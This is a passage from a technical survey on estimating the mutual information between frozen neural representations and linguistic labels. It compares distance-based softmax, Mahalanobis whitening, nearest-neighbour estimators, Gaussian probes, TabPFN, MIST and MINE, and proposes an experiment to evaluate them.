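This pattern makes the formula T = 2σ² unreliable. For example, suppose two equally common labels have centroids 4 apart in 768 dimensions, with a variance of 4 along the line joining the centroids and 1 in every other direction. The average variance is 1.004, so the formula gives T = 2.01. The correct temperature is 8, because only the variance along the line affects the label probabilities. The nearer centroid gives the correct label 84% of the time at either temperature, but the lower bound is 0.49 bits with T = 8 and −0.03 bits with T = 2.01.

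Fitting the temperature on validation data solves the problem for two labels. With many labels, pairs overlap by different amounts, so a single temperature can only be a compromise. Among the 89 DINOv3 categories with similar spreads (1.2 to 1.3 times the length of the centroid), accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. Avidan and colleagues also found heavy tails, meaning more extreme examples than in a Gaussian, which could make confident errors more common.

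### Whitening, Mahalanobis distance and cosine

Whitening rescales the space so that the points of each label vary equally in every direction on average. Measuring squared Euclidean distance afterwards is the same as using the squared Mahalanobis distance in the original space:

$$d_M^2(x,c) = (x-c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-c)$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the points around their own centroids, averaged over the labels. Whitening can improve accuracy as well as calibration. For example, suppose the points for two labels are Gaussian, with centroids at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 100 in the second. Ordinary distance weights both coordinates equally, and choosing the nearer centroid gives the right label only 58% of the time. Mahalanobis distance raises this to 84% by giving the noisy second coordinate little weight. Adjusting the temperature could not produce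 this improvement, because it does not change which centroid is nearest.

Mahalanobis distance also doesn't depend on the units. If an invertible matrix A transforms all the vectors, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the A's cancel in the formula. Trained linear probes have a similar property, since changing the weights can undo any such transformation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) requires this kind of stability of probes and proves that the only suitable finite-dimensional families of scores are polynomials up to some fixed degree, of which linear scores are the simplest case. A family based on ordinary Euclidean distance doesn't meet the requirement, because stretching one coordinate changes which points are close.

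Whitening requires enough data to estimate Σ, which has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 dimensions. The preposition-role task has only 4,282 training examples. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is to mix it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which introduces another number to tune. Using whitened distances to centroids still gives a linear classifier, with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹c_y, so it can't outperform the best linear probe.

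Cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, so multiplying them all by 10 has no effect. But the temperature matters more, because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. With 17 labels and T = 1, even a point with a cosine of 1 to the correct centroid and −1 to all the others gets a probability of only 1/(1 + 16e^(−2)) = 0.316, so the loss can't fall below 1.66 bits. This limit helps explain a disagreement in the few-shot literature. Snell and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine and suspected the reason was that cosine distance isn't a Bregman divergence. Oreshkin and colleagues attributed the gap of more than 10% to scale and reported closing it by scaling the scores.

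Cosine also depends on where the origin is. If all the vectors share a large component, every cosine is close to 1, so one should usually subtract the overall mean first.

Other work suggests learning or deriving a better distance. *Deep Metric Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2021) reviews methods that learn a scale for each dimension or a Mahalanobis distance for each task. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park et al.) derives a non-Euclidean measure of angles and lengths in language models and tests it on LLaMA-2. Any of these distances could improve the estimate, but learning one from labels requires training, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

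### An experiment to test the proposal

A direct test would compare the distance softmax with trained probes on the same frozen representations. The five representations and five tasks of Zhou and Srikumar would be a good starting point because their clusters and accuracies are already known. Each dataset needs to be split into three parts, one for forming clusters and training probes, one for choosing temperatures and other settings, and one used only for the final evaluation.

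The main comparison would include

- the softmax over hull distances, with T = 1 and with a fitted temperature;
- the softmax over squared distances to centroids, with and without whitening;
- kernel regression with a fitted bandwidth;
- logistic regression and networks with one or two hidden layers, each with its own fitted temperature.

The comparison would use the same test words for every method and measure cross-entropy in bits. For the trained probes, Hewitt and colleagues estimate V-entropy the same way. It is important to give the trained probes a temperature too, since otherwise the distance methods could score better only because they were calibrated.

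The preposition test set of 457 examples is too small for the purpose. If the loss on any example is at most 10 bits, the standard 95% margin is 0.64 bits for 457 examples and 0.21 bits for the 4,323 part-of-speech examples. Comparing the methods' losses word by word would help, because most methods find the same words difficult. Resampling whole sentences would then give a confidence interval for each difference that accounts for dependence between words in the same sentence.

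The methods should be tested on artificial data first, because the true mutual information is known. With spherical Gaussians, the centroid softmax should recover nearly all of it. Stretching the Gaussians along the line between the centroids would show how much whitening helps, and the square would test whether hull distances capture information that linear methods miss. With randomly shuffled labels, every method's bound on new data should be about 0 or less. Multiplying all the vectors by 10 should not change the results once each method has its own temperature.

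The experiment on real representations should vary the number of training examples. The distance methods are most likely to compete when there are few labels and flexible probes overfit, while trained probes should do better as the data grow. The proposal would be useful if the fitted hull softmax came within a few hundredths of a bit of the best trained probe and ranked the representations in the same order. RoBERTa-large would be an especially hard test because the nearest-cluster rule underrated it. If logistic regression matched or beat the distance softmax at every dataset size, there would be little reason to use distances.

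## Nearest-neighbour, Gaussian and pretrained estimators

A softmax over distances is one of several ways to estimate p(y|x) without training a probe for each task. A researcher can also count the labels of nearby points, fit a Gaussian to the representations with each label, or use a network pretrained on synthetic data. Some methods skip p(y|x) and estimate the mutual information directly.

### Counting the labels of nearby points

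The simplest method finds the k labelled points nearest to a new representation x and uses the frequencies of their labels:

$$q(y|x) = \frac{k_y}{k}$$

Here k_y is the number of neighbours with label y. If eight of the ten nearest words are nouns and two are verbs, "noun" gets a probability of 0.8. Multiplying every vector by 10 doesn't change which points are nearest, so this method needs no temperature.

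Raw label frequencies among the neighbours cannot be used to estimate mutual information, because a possible label can get a probability of 0, which makes the expected cross-entropy infinite. In the example with two labels, the likelier one has a true probability of 0.9 and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If ten neighbours share these probabilities, all ten have the likelier label 35% of the time, and the other label gets a probability of 0. A common remedy is to add 1 to each label's count. The average cross-entropy is then 0.518 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.482 bits on the mutual information. With 100 neighbours, the bound is within 0.01 bits of the true value.

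Using more neighbours only helps if they have the same label probabilities as x, so they have to be close to it, and in high dimensions they usually aren't. If points are spread evenly through a cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has sides 10% as long in two dimensions, 63% as long in ten and 99.4% as long in 768, which is nearly the full range of every coordinate. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the problem is less severe than this calculation suggests.

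In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) compared a network's softmax probabilities for each test image with the label frequencies among the nearest training images. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and represented each image by the 256 numbers from the layer before the output. The median chi-square distance between the probabilities and the frequencies was 0.143, which they describe as very close.

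However, they tried neighbourhoods of 10 to 300 images and kept the best match for each test image, so any single size would have matched less well overall. A distance of 0.143 can also mean a meaningful error in bits. Under one common definition of chi-square distance, it is the distance between probabilities of 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first pair is correct, predicting with the second increases the expected log loss by 0.415 bits.

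Another of their experiments used known label probabilities. They gave 30% of the training images a label drawn at random from all ten, so an image kept its original label with probability 0.73 and had each other label with probability 0.03. The softmax outputs of a network trained on these labels were close to those values. In both experiments the network had learned its features from the labels being predicted, whereas a probing study usually looks for labels that the network was not trained on.

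### From neighbour distances to mutual information

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004), use neighbour distances to estimate mutual information without computing p(y|x). Their method is for two continuous variables and works on N pairs (x, y):

1. For each pair, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in x and in y.
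2. Count the points that are closer than this in x alone, n_x, and in y alone, n_y.
3. Combine the counts from all N pairs:

$$\hat{I}(X;Y) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\psi(n_x(i)+1)+\psi(n_y(i)+1)\right]$$

The digamma function, ψ, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats. The value of k is usually small. For example, *Averaging Is Probably Not the Optimum Way of Aggregating Parameters* uses k = 3 after tuning.

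*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains that Kraskov and colleagues use the same distance for all the counts because the errors probably wouldn't cancel if they estimated the entropies of x, y and the pair separately and combined them. In their tests on independent variables, the mutual information estimate was zero apart from random fluctuations.

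This method needs a distance between labels, and there is no natural distance between "noun" and "verb". *Information Theory Filters for Wavelet Packet Coefficient Selection* (2011), a study of corrosion sounds, avoids the problem by estimating the entropy of the vectors for each label and subtracting the average from their overall entropy. Most terms cancel, leaving

$$\hat{I}(X;Y) = \psi(N) - \sum_y \frac{N_y}{N}\,\psi(N_y) - \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\varepsilon_y(i)}{\varepsilon(i)}$$

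N_y is the number of points with label y, and d is the number of dimensions. ε(i) is the distance from point i to its kth nearest neighbour of any label, and ε_y(i) is the distance to its kth nearest neighbour with the same label. The first two terms are roughly the label entropy. If each point's k nearest neighbours all share its label, the two distances are equal and the estimate is roughly the label entropy.

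The factor d makes this formula sensitive to small errors in distance. Suppose two equally common labels are unrelated to the vectors. Finding k neighbours with the same label then takes about twice the volume, so ε_y is larger than ε by a factor of 2^(1/d). This factor is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.0009 in 768, where a 0.09% difference in distance therefore separates 1 bit of information from none. A 1% error in the ratio would shift the estimate by about 11 bits.

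Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, introduced an estimator for the same case that uses counts and has no factor of d. For each point, it finds the distance to the kth nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts the m points of any label within that distance:

$$\hat{I}(X;Y) = \psi(N)+\psi(k)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\psi(N_{y_i})+\psi(m_i)\right]$$

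Suppose a dataset has 500 nouns and 500 verbs, and k is 3. If one verb is closer to a given noun than its third-nearest noun is, m is 4. That noun contributes 0.694 − 0.333 = 0.360 nats, or 0.52 bits, to the average. It would contribute 1.00 bits with no verb that close, and −0.13 bits with three.

Ross's estimator still assumes that label probabilities barely change within each neighbourhood, an assumption that fails when neighbourhoods are wide. Its estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't a lower bound on the mutual information. Computing q(y|x) from the same neighbours and scoring q on held-out words gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

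One way to handle high-dimensional vectors is to project them to fewer dimensions first. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, studied images altered so that networks trained on them perform badly on ordinary images. They projected the features of original and altered images to one dimension and estimated the mutual information between them with histograms, kernel density estimates, nearest neighbours and a neural estimator. The values differed, but all four methods gave lower estimates for the more effective alterations. However, projection changes the quantity being estimated. On the square whose opposite corners share a label, keeping only the horizontal coordinate discards the whole bit of information about the label.

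### Fitting a Gaussian to each label

A generative probe models the representations of each label and then uses Bayes' rule to get the label probabilities. With a Gaussian for each label,

$$q(y|x) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_y,\Sigma_y)}{\sum_k p(k)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}$$

Here μ_y is the average vector for label y, and Σ_y is the covariance of its vectors. Because each label has its own covariance, the boundaries between labels can be curved. The model can also separate the labels in the square, because the two coordinates rise together for one label and move in opposite directions for the other.

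*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) uses Gaussians to find which dimensions of a representation encode a grammatical property. Finding them requires comparing probes on many subsets of dimensions. Even a greedy search, which adds the most useful dimension at each step, compares 37,175 subsets to choose the first 50 of 768 dimensions. Training a new classifier for each subset would take far too long.

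A Gaussian model needs to be fitted only once for all subsets of dimensions. Deleting the entries of μ_y and the rows and columns of Σ_y for the excluded dimensions gives the model's exact marginal distribution over the remaining ones.

Deleting weights from a linear probe doesn't work the same way. Suppose the first coordinate is the label, coded as 1 or −1, plus noise, and the second is almost the same noise. A linear probe learns to use large weights to subtract the second coordinate from the first. If the second weight is deleted, the large weight on the first coordinate makes the probe extremely overconfident. The Gaussian model still accounts for the noise because Σ_y includes its variance.

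Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and fastText in 36 languages. They found that fastText concentrates most of the information about a property in fewer dimensions than BERT does. Their estimates of mutual information began to fall after a certain number of dimensions, although adding a dimension can never reduce the true value. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) attributes the fall to dimensions that don't follow a Gaussian distribution. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also describes this as a major limitation of the method.

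A one-dimensional example shows how badly the assumption can fail. Suppose label A has the value −1 or 1 with equal probability, while label B has the value 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. The value determines the label, so if the labels are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit. But the values for both labels have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the fitted Gaussians are identical, q is always 0.5, and the lower bound is 0 bits.

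Too little data could also make the estimates fall. In 768 dimensions, the covariance matrices for the 46 preposition roles would have 13.6 million distinct entries, far more than 4,282 training examples can determine. The falling curves show that the model gets worse as dimensions are added, but they don't separate these two causes.

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* avoids the Gaussian assumption by training one classifier on randomly chosen subsets of dimensions, so that the same weights work for many subsets. It did far better than the Gaussian probe when the subsets were large. The gap was smaller when measured by accuracy, which the paper attributes to accuracy ignoring the probe's confidence. Sharing weights loses some performance compared with retraining the probe for every subset, but retraining was so slow that the paper tested this on only six properties, each in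 a different language.

### Pretrained tabular classifiers

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. It takes a set of labelled examples, D, and a new row, x, and outputs q(y|x, D). *TabClustPFN* (2026) explains that TabPFN's weights stay fixed and that prediction takes a single pass through the network.

Its developers trained it on synthetic datasets. They split each dataset into labelled examples and queries, and trained the network to give the queries' labels a high probability. The overview *TabPFN* (2025) gives the quantity that this training approximates:

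$$p(y|x,D) = \int \pi(y|x)\,p(\pi|D)\,d\pi$$

Each π is a possible distribution of the data, and p(π|D) is its probability after seeing the examples. If two distributions are equally probable and give "noun" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the prediction is their average, 0.7. Pimentel and Cotterell had to replace a similar average with a single set of weights, whereas TabPFN approximates the average directly. *TabCUQ* (2026) points out that TabPFN does this without constructing p(π|D) or evaluating the integral.

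In a probing study, D would be the annotated words with their vectors, and x would be the vector of a new word. The usual lower bound on mutual information would still hold if the test words were not in D. TabPFN could also replace the trained probes in an online code, since Alice and Bob would only need to add each new block of labels to D.

The quality of the estimate depends on how well the synthetic data match the real data. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that TabPFN's uncertainty follows from the prior its designers chose. They generated the synthetic data from structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of some of the others plus noise. A language model's vectors come from a very different process, so the probabilities may need recalibrating. *TabCUQ* adds that estimates can be biased when the context is small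 and can vary with the examples in it, which is a reason to repeat the measurement with several random choices of D.

The computation required is proportional to N_c(N_c + N_q), where N_c is the number of labelled examples and N_q the number of queries. Using all 950,028 training words of the Penn Treebank would take over 40,000 times as much computation as the preposition-role task, even before counting any test words. Recent versions store the processed examples, so later queries don't repeat the most computationally intensive part.

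TabPFN is therefore best suited to small datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a newer version, cites a comparison on 31 soil datasets with 30 to 460 samples each, in which TabPFN performed best. Soil measurements resemble its training data much more than a language model's vectors do, so the comparison doesn't show how well TabPFN would work as a probe.

### A network that outputs mutual information

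In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to read a whole sample of (x, y) pairs and output a single estimate of their mutual information. To make training examples, they started from simple distributions whose mutual information is known and applied invertible transformations, which make the data more complicated but leave the mutual information unchanged. The resulting 625,000 training datasets came from 16 families of distributions, and each dataset had 10 to 500 pairs and 2 to 32 dimensions.

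Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the true mutual information. The best possible output is therefore the average mutual information of the training distributions that could have produced the sample, weighted by how likely each one is given that sample.

They tested MIST on 2,340 new datasets, some from families seen in training and some from new families. These are average squared errors, for the smallest and largest samples:

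| Method | Seen families, 10–100 pairs | Seen families, 300–500 pairs | New families, 10–100 pairs | New families, 300–500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraskov and colleagues | 30 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| VCE | 15 | 16 | 26 | 24 |
| MINE | 6,300 | 120,000 | 7,100 | 33,000 |
| MIST | 3.1 | 0.28 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

Gritsai and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour method the next best after MIST, but VCE, a neural method also from 2025, had a lower average error in every group. However, VCE produced no estimate for nearly half of the datasets in the smallest group.

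An average squared error of 8.8 is still large. Its square root is about 3, while mutual information with 45 part-of-speech tags can't exceed 3.81 nats (5.49 bits). But the true values in these experiments ranged from 0 to 40, and the averages don't show how accurate MIST is when the true value is small.

A second version of MIST builds intervals from predicted quantiles, which are values that the true answer should fall below a stated share of the time. On families seen in training, the upper limits were too low in 4.3% of cases and the lower limits too high in 9.6%. On new families, these figures rose to 27.5% and 15.8%. The intervals are therefore much less reliable on new families, though Gritsai and colleagues describe them as well calibrated there too.

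MIST's estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound or to approach the true value as the sample grows. McAllester and Stratos's theorem limits any guaranteed lower bound from 500 pairs to about 17.4 nats. MIST can output higher values because it relies on the sample resembling its training data. Its estimates also failed tests of the data-processing inequality and of additivity across independent variables.

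Ordinary probing data fall outside MIST's training range because BERT-base vectors have 768 dimensions and part-of-speech labels are discrete. Gritsai and colleagues list discrete data as a potentially difficult case, and they recommend projecting larger vectors to fewer than 32 dimensions, which can discard information. They also found that MIST's errors grew as its internal representation of a dataset got further from those of the training datasets (rank correlation 0.69), so this distance can be used to check for unfamiliar data. But MIST never outputs q(y|x), so researchers cannot see which words account for the estimate or correct its calibration.

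### Training a separate critic

MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a new network for each pair of variables. The network, called a critic, gives each pair a score T(x, y). Training raises the scores of real pairs relative to those of shuffled pairs, which combine an x with a y from another example. The estimate comes from the inequality

$$I(X;Y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[T(x,y)\right] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\left[e^{T(x,y)}\right]$$

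For a label with few values, the critic has no advantage over a classifier. Setting T(x, y) = ln(q(y|x)/p(y)) makes the second average equal to 1, because the probabilities q(y|x) add up to 1 for every x. Its logarithm is 0, and the first average is H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, which is the classifier's usual bound. Conversely, any critic can be turned into a classifier:

$$q(y|x) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{T(x,y)}}{\sum_k p(k)\,e^{T(x,k)}}$$

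This classifier's bound is at least as high as the critic's, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The classifier also avoids a problem with MINE, where a few shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average. If a finite sample misses them, the estimate is too high and may exceed the true mutual information.

MINE is more useful when y is a complicated vector whose values no softmax can list. In *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to diffusion transformers, image generators that learn to predict the noise mixed into a picture. They trained two models that differed only in whether long connections passed information from early layers directly to late ones. The internal features of the model with these connections did better on all six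 image-understanding benchmarks.

They then used MINE to estimate how much information each layer carried about the clean image and about the added noise. With the long connections, the middle layers carried more information about the image and less about the noise. Since MINE "can be sensitive", they repeated the measurement with two critic sizes and three random seeds for each, and got the same result. The critic received each layer's output averaged over all positions in the image, so the estimates miss any information lost in the averaging.

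Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, had less success. They wanted to measure how much information a network's internal representation kept about its input image, but MINE had "nearly no convergence" on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They instead subtracted one fitted entropy from another, as McAllester and Stratos had proposed. Adilova and colleagues call the result a lower bound, but this holds only if the error in the conditional entropy is at least as large as the error in the other entropy. They argue that this is usually true but don't prove it.

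### Comparing the methods

The lower bounds in this table apply to averages over the true distribution, with the estimator fixed before testing. The table also includes a trained probe for comparison.

| Method | What the researcher fits | Main assumption | Lower bound on mutual information? | High dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Weights | The architecture can approximate p(y|x) | Yes | Can overfit when labels are scarce |
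| Neighbour label frequencies | k and the amount added to each count | Neighbours have similar label probabilities | Yes | Neighbourhoods become too wide |
| Kraskov and colleagues; Ross | k | Probabilities change little within a neighbourhood | No | Same problem; the former gave estimates that were too low in the MIST tests |
| Gaussian for each label | Means and covariances | Each label's vectors are Gaussian | Yes | Covariances need many examples; estimates fell as dimensions were added |
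| TabPFN | Nothing; labelled examples are an input | The data resemble its synthetic training data | Yes | Depends on how closely the vectors match its training data |
| MIST | Nothing | The sample resembles its training datasets | No | Trained on 2 to 32 dimensions |
| MINE | A critic | The critic can learn which pairs belong together | Yes, but finite samples can push it too high | Often needs very large samples; barely converged on an 18-layer image network |
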